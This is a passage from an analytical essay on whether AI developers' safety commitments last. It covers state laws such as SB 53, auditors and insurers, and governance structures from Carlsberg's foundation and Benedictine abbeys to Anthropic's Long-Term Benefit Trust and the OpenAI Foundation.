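Anthropic's decision two months later, in February 2026, to drop the pledge to pause from its scaling policy gives some idea of who is right. If that policy had been the framework SB 53 requires, the law would still have allowed the change, as long as the company published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both anyway, so the law would have made almost no difference to the most important withdrawal in the policy's history.

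A binding version of the same policy would have made a difference to smaller failures. Anthropic's admission in 2024 that some tests were three days late, for example, could have led to a fine. A company with good intentions therefore has a reason to keep its most precise promises out of any document that a court can enforce. So does a company that hopes to avoid such promises altogether, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

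In this case, the law held the weaker commitment in place, while the stronger one stayed as easy to withdraw as before. The law may affect companies with weaker policies more. xAI broke its own limit on lying in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If a company broke a similar rule in its SB 53 framework today, California's attorney general could sue it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so a court could in principle decide whether OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework was legitimate.

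CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed and that the ones that passed mirrored existing industry practice. Voluntary policies therefore have more influence than their legal status suggests, because they become the model for later legal minimums. Companies that weaken their policies now may also lower the requirements that legislators later set.

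### Auditors and insurers

Illinois's audits could supply the informed outsiders that Responsible Care lacked at first. An auditor with access to internal records could find neglected rules that readers of public documents would miss. But Gallagher points out that an audit is only as good as the standard it uses, and that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to satisfy.

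Financial accounting avoids this by separating the jobs. Companies keep the books and auditors check them, but a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government decides what results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but they disagree about whether the companies should.

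An insurer could also act as an inspector by charging a careless developer more, requiring certain precautions or refusing coverage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that this works best for catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. Some developers may also be too small to pay for the damage a catastrophe would do, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter them enough.

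Trout doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer on its own. Insurers sometimes charge too little in order to win customers, or reward paperwork instead of safety, and buying cover can make a company less careful. Trout proposes legally requiring catastrophe insurance in a way that encourages the main developers to form a specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. Companies would not be allowed to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. This would resemble the nuclear operators' arrangement, in which every member pays for another member's accident and so has a reason to care about its conduct. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research. The hardest practical problem may be pricing insurance against a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

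### When the law itself is at risk

A commitment that depends on a law is also at risk if that law is repealed or overridden. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws while proposing no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress agreed, the relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois could all lose force on the same day.

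A law can help a commitment last even if the law might be repealed. Suppose that a company withdraws a commitment at a yearly hazard of 0.15 without a law and 0.03 with one. The chance that the commitment lasts five years is then 47% without the law and 86% with it. Now suppose that the law has a yearly repeal hazard of 0.10, and that the higher withdrawal rate applies after repeal. The chance that both the law and the commitment last five years is exp(−0.13 × 5), or 52%, and there is a 25% chance that the law is repealed but the commitment still lasts. The commitment's total chance of lasting is therefore 77%, which is much closer to the 86% under a permanent law than to the 47% without one.

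Companies don't always return to their old habits when legal pressure weakens. When the Reagan administration reduced enforcement of equal-opportunity law in the 1980s, the specialists who ran companies' equal-opportunity offices began to argue that a diverse workforce was good for business. Many of their programs survived as "diversity management", a change Kelly and Dobbin describe in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (1998). AI compliance staff who lost their legal mandate could also argue that their work is good for business, but they would probably find it easier to defend precautions that customers notice than ones that only delay a release.

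## Ownership and governance structures that have outlasted their founders

Legislators can repeal a law that protects a company's purpose. Founders can also try to protect that purpose from inside the company by deciding who will own the company and who will choose its directors. Foundations that 19th-century owners set up still control the brewer Carlsberg and the optics maker Zeiss, and Benedictine monks still follow a rule from the sixth century.

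Age alone is poor evidence that a structure works. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt a protective structure that has no effect, and each faces the yearly failure hazard of 0.05 used earlier. After 100 years, about seven remain. Someone who studied only those seven would find the structure in every one and might credit it with their survival, an error called survivorship bias. If the structure had halved the hazard, about 82 companies would remain, but an observer could notice the difference only by knowing how many had started. The most useful studies therefore count the failures too, and compare organizations that had the structure with organizations that had a different one.

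### Companies that belong to foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and has no owners of its own. The founder gives it the shares, and its charter governs how it uses the votes and dividends. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and later left it the brewery. Such foundations are common in northern Europe but rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law largely stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

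*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark kept the same owners and managers for longer, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite a Danish estimate that about 60% of such companies last 40 years, compared with 10% of others. If the hazard rate were constant over time, those figures would put it at about 0.013 a year for foundation-owned companies and 0.058 for the rest.

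Foundation ownership probably gives a company some survival advantage. A foundation has no heirs to quarrel over the business and never needs to sell it to pay an inheritance tax. Low debt lets a company get through several bad years. Part of the advantage is true by definition, because a company that nobody can buy can't disappear in a takeover.

But founders seldom give a foundation a business that is about to fail. Suppose that every transfer happens when a company is 20 years old, and that the foundation then makes no difference. If 10% of ordinary companies survive 40 years at a constant hazard, about 32% of those that reach 20 will also reach 40. In a study that measured survival from each company's founding, foundation ownership would appear to triple the survival rate, although the foundations had only received companies that had already lasted 20 years. A fair comparison would match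 each foundation-owned company with others of the same age, size and profitability at the time of the transfer.

When a charitable foundation owns a company, the charitable purpose has often survived along with the company. The Carlsberg Foundation still pays for research after 150 years. But its purpose is mainly about how to spend the profits from beer, and a brewery can fund research while competing as hard as its rivals. An AI safety commitment restricts how the company earns its money, and such a restriction is much harder to sustain. For example, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German engineering company, yet in 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million over its part in the diesel emissions scandal.

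Many foundations also have a duty to keep their company in business, so the company's survival may itself be the foundation's purpose. When growth slowed at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk in 2025, the foundation that controls it forced out the chairman and six other directors. The foundation used its power over the board to improve the company's performance, but trustees who oversee an AI developer might have to use the same power to slow their company's growth.

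### Benedictine abbeys

For *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2010), Katja Rost, Emil Inauen, Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey tried to include every Benedictine abbey that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They counted abbeys that had closed, which avoided the most obvious survivorship bias. The abbeys lasted almost 500 years on average, and only about a quarter closed because of internal failures such as mismanagement or a breakdown of discipline. Outside events, including the Reformation and the German states' seizure of church property around 1803, closed most of the others.

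The abbeys' average life of 500 years corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 0.002, of which internal failure accounts for 0.0005. The estimate is rough because the seizures ended many abbeys at once, and nobody knows how long they would otherwise have lasted.

Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' internal rules for their survival. The monks elect their abbot, who must consult the whole community on important matters, including its youngest members, under the Rule of Saint Benedict. Newcomers live in the monastery for at least a year before they take vows, so that they and the community can find out whether they belong there. Every few years, visitors from other monasteries inspect the abbey and question the monks. These visitors can recognize lapses because they live by the same rule.

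The study has no comparison group of religious houses with different rules, so it can't show how much these practices mattered. Abbeys also owned land and had the protection of a powerful church, which may have helped them survive. The study counted an abbey as a survivor as long as it stayed open, even if it had become rich and lax. In 1098 a group of monks left the French abbey of Molesme because they thought it no longer followed the Rule strictly enough, and founded Cîteaux, the first Cistercian house. Like Anthropic's founders, they tried to preserve a purpose by leaving an organization they thought had neglected it.

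### Ben & Jerry's after its sale

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was known for its political causes when Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million. Its founders later said that the law had left them little choice but to accept. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz disputed this in *The Truth About Ben and Jerry's* (2012), pointing out that the company had strong defenses against a hostile bid. If they are right, the directors made the mistake Hart and Zingales described, wrongly believing that they had to take the highest price.

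As an unusual safeguard, the sale agreement gave responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand to an independent board whose members mostly chose their own successors. Unilever would control finances and operations and appoint the chief executive.

This worked tolerably for about two decades, until the two sides disagreed about an expensive decision. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which went on selling there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled that December. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025 in protest at the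 loss of independence.

Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 Magnum introduced a nine-year limit for members of the independent board, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue. Magnum presented the limit as good governance, and long-serving boards do sometimes need new members. But the limit also removed the owner's main critic from a board that was supposed to be independent of the owner.

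Ben & Jerry's independent board had a written purpose and the right to sue, which is more than most safety teams have. It didn't control the budget or the choice of chief executive, so it had to ask a court to stop decisions that Unilever had already made. Even so, the board kept up a public dispute with Unilever for four years, which a brand manager there probably could not have done.

### Companies that dropped a public-benefit status

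Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. It had given up the status by May 2024, little more than a year later. The change attracted almost no attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025. CNBC also found that a lawyer for Musk had still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025.

In 2017, the online marketplace Etsy gave up its certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental conduct. Keeping it would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation. Etsy let the certification lapse after pressure from investors had led to a new chief executive and layoffs.

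Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, made it easier in 2020 for a company to give up public benefit corporation status. The directors and a simple majority of the voting shares can now end it, down from two thirds of the shares, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. A founder who wants the status to last therefore has to write a higher threshold into the charter.

### What the durable structures have in common

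Five features recur in these cases, though the evidence for some is thin. Only the Danish research has a comparison group, and it doesn't test the features separately.

The best-supported structure is one in which nobody can buy control. The foundation set up by Carlsberg's founder, Jacobsen, has held a majority of the company's votes since the 19th century, while Ben & Jerry's lost control of the budget for its mission once its shares were for sale. Control can also be separated from profit. At Bosch, a charitable foundation owns 94% of the shares but has no votes, and a separate trust holds about 93% of the votes with almost no financial stake.

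A guardian should also have income that doesn't depend on the company it oversees, or being strict will reduce its own income. The abbeys had income from their land, so nobody outside could threaten to cut their budgets. But the Danish foundations have lasted even though they live largely on dividends from the companies they control. Independent income probably matters more when the purpose conflicts with profit than it has for breweries.

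Guardians also have to be replaced without letting the people they oversee choose their successors. Monks elect their abbot. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the Carlsberg Foundation's board from among its own members, so the brewery's managers can't appoint their friends. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner found a way to change the terms on which board members serve.

The people appointed to protect an organization's purpose may stop doing so, and an outsider then needs standing, the legal right to sue them. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company, and funds a school for poor children, tried to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general won an injunction, and the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. The trustees could argue that diversifying would have been good for the school, so an outsider with standing may also block a sensible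 change.

The last feature is a charter that is hard to amend, though even such a charter can be changed when the company needs money. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own most of the brewery's capital, which limited the company's growth. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to a quarter, which let Carlsberg issue new shares and buy much of a British rival. The foundation kept control because the charter still required it to hold a majority of the votes.

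### Who controls Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's version of the guardian. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust, as announced that year, would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. It now has rights over four of the seven seats. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the trust should help it strike the balance its legal form requires.

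The founders also have a special share, Class F, which their joint company holds. It carries the 50.1% of general votes described earlier and decides the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares. The seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company, and issuing more stock can't dilute their share of the vote.

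Anthropic's largest outside investors have no general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the listing, both in nonvoting stock. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of nonvoting stock alongside the public offering. Suppliers have some influence through their contracts that they don't have through their shares, because the contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner notes that this doesn't show any supplier has used the contracts to pressure the company.

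A hostile bidder therefore couldn't buy Anthropic without the founders' consent. Its public-benefit status also helps it resist a takeover, because directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh concerns about how a buyer would run the company against the price. Twitter's directors, by contrast, could hardly refuse Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he would run the site badly, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

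The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

Suppose the trustees want to stop a release and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can replace their three directors with people who will vote no, while the founders' three vote yes. The fourth director on the trust's side then has the deciding vote. If that director votes yes, the trustees can't remove them without the founders' cooperation. If the seat is empty and the two sides can't agree on anyone to fill it, the vote is three to three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before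 the listing. One of the trust's four seats was empty when loops wrote in early October, five months after Jay Kreps resigned from it.

Even with well short of a majority, the trust can still make trouble for the founders, since three directors can demand documents, object formally and resign publicly. But replacing directors is slow, and releases are frequent. The registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

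### The trustees and how they can lose their power

The trust has seats for five trustees, four of which were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023.

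Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic says that trustees consult the company when choosing new trustees and have no financial stake in it.

One advantage of short terms and rapid turnover may be that trustees don't have time to grow fond of the managers. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that those with more distance between the foundation and the managers performed better financially. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also cites research suggesting that such companies do well when foundation directors think of themselves as owners, and suggests that people on one-year terms probably won't. A trustee who has served for 12 months may not know enough about training models to question what engineers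 say. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust could also be ended over its trustees' objections. Before the listing, according to loops, converting its special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

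If that reading is right, Anthropic's charter formalizes the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, in which most of the staff backed a popular chief executive. Employees vote through a special class of stock, and they lose it if they go to work for a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The rule keeps rivals from gaining a vote, but a researcher who leaves for another developer in protest can no longer vote to defend the trust, while colleagues who stay have a large financial interest in the share price.

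The override is defensible because five people who answer to nobody could govern very badly, and a company might need some way to remove them. Requiring both founders and employees to agree sets a higher bar than the simple majority that Delaware law would accept for dropping public-benefit status, though this requirement protects the mission better against investors than against insiders.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

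The OpenAI Foundation's powers are simpler and, on paper, stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. The foundation names every director of the company that runs the business, while Anthropic's trust is guaranteed only three appointments. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over a particular model.

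The people who hold these powers are less separate from the business. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often have to overrule themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception, as the attorneys general required. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first five trustees, joined the Foundation in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee ordinarily judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee must intervene to change that judgment.

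The Foundation also owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $222 billion at OpenAI's most recent valuation of $852 billion. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have $22 billion less to give away. Its directors could reasonably think that curing diseases with that money would do more good than a delay. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement stronger than OpenAI's first restructuring plan.

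The table sets the two structures against the five features.

| Feature | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Control that nobody can buy | Strong against investors, because the founders and the trust hold the decisive shares | Strong, because the Foundation names every director |
| Income independent of the company | Trustees have no stake, but the trust's share earns nothing to pay for staff or lawyers | Weak, because most of its wealth is OpenAI stock |
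| Renewal of guardians | Trustees choose successors each year, in consultation with the company | Directors choose their own successors, and most serve on both boards |
| Someone who can enforce the purpose | The company and large, long-term stockholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| High bar to amendment | High for investors, lower for founders and employees acting together | OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before major changes |

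Anthropic's trustees have nothing to gain from a release, but they may not have the power to stop it. The Foundation's directors have that power but a great deal to lose by using it. Combining trustees who have no stake with a committee that can halt a model would improve on both structures, and each part already exists at one of the two companies.

### Who can take the trustees to court

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people, so its founding agreement has to specify who may enforce it. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* objects that this puts the wrong people in charge of enforcement. The people a dangerous model might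 harm can't sue. Shareholders might sue trustees whose caution costs them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow the release of a profitable and dangerous model.

The objection is right about most investors' incentives, but some shareholders care about more than returns. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so charities could become large shareholders. It is uncertain whether they would act independently. According to Rijo, two charities that already own shares have signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote those shares. A proxy does not necessarily transfer the right to sue, but a charity that has given the chief executive its votes seems unlikely to sue.

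The listing also gave smaller shareholders a way to sue the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. An advocacy group could afford that, whereas 2% of the company would cost more than $20 billion. But judges rarely second-guess a board that made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so such a suit might achieve more through the documents it revealed than through a court ruling.

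OpenAI's critics can't sue the Foundation either, but they can complain to two attorneys general, who have the power to act for the public. These officials are limited as a safeguard because they are elected, or appointed by future elected officials, and have many other duties. An attorney general can move quickly when a sale threatens local jobs, as Hershey's trustees discovered, but voters would be less likely to notice a slow weakening of safety tests.

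People with standing need information to use it. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal criticized the trust's undisclosed terms in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement. It has also begun a yearly report on its public purpose, which ends with a comment by the trust (Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026)). Because the company writes the assessment, a trustee's dissent in that comment would be more useful than the rest of the report. OpenAI's Foundation discloses less about how it uses its powers, and Aprill said that outsiders find it very hard to tell how well such an organization is governed.

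### When Anthropic's founders leave

Neither structure has yet outlived its founders' time in charge, and all seven of Anthropic's co-founders are still at the company. Their voting majority alone does not guarantee much. Google put its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but it deleted its pledge on weapons in 2025, while its two founders held a majority of the votes.

Anthropic's charter at least plans for a handover. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If each founder leaves independently at a yearly hazard h, the expected wait until only two remain is

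wait = (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) / h = 1.09 / h

or about 22 years at a hazard of 0.05 and 11 years at 0.10. OpenAI lost eight of its eleven founders in nine years, a hazard of about 0.14, and at that rate the wait would be under eight years. Anthropic's founders have been much more loyal so far. They are also friends and relatives who might leave together, which would make the timing harder to predict.

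Until then, a disagreement among the founders would matter more than one founder leaving. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, so public investors would decide the founders' three seats. The trust would still choose its own three directors and keep its claim on a fourth. Once the founders' share is gone, investors will always elect the directors for the founders' three seats, and the nominating committee that can veto the trust's fourth director may no longer side with the founders or the trust.

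Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. Its trustees would then be people who haven't been chosen yet and who may never have used their powers against the company. Novo Nordisk's foundation had decades of practice as an owner before it replaced most of a board. Anthropic's trustees could get some practice before the founders leave, for example by insisting on a director the founders don't want or publishing a disagreement about a release. At OpenAI, the first such occasion will probably be the choice of Altman's successor, made by a board that the Foundation appoints and Altman sits on.
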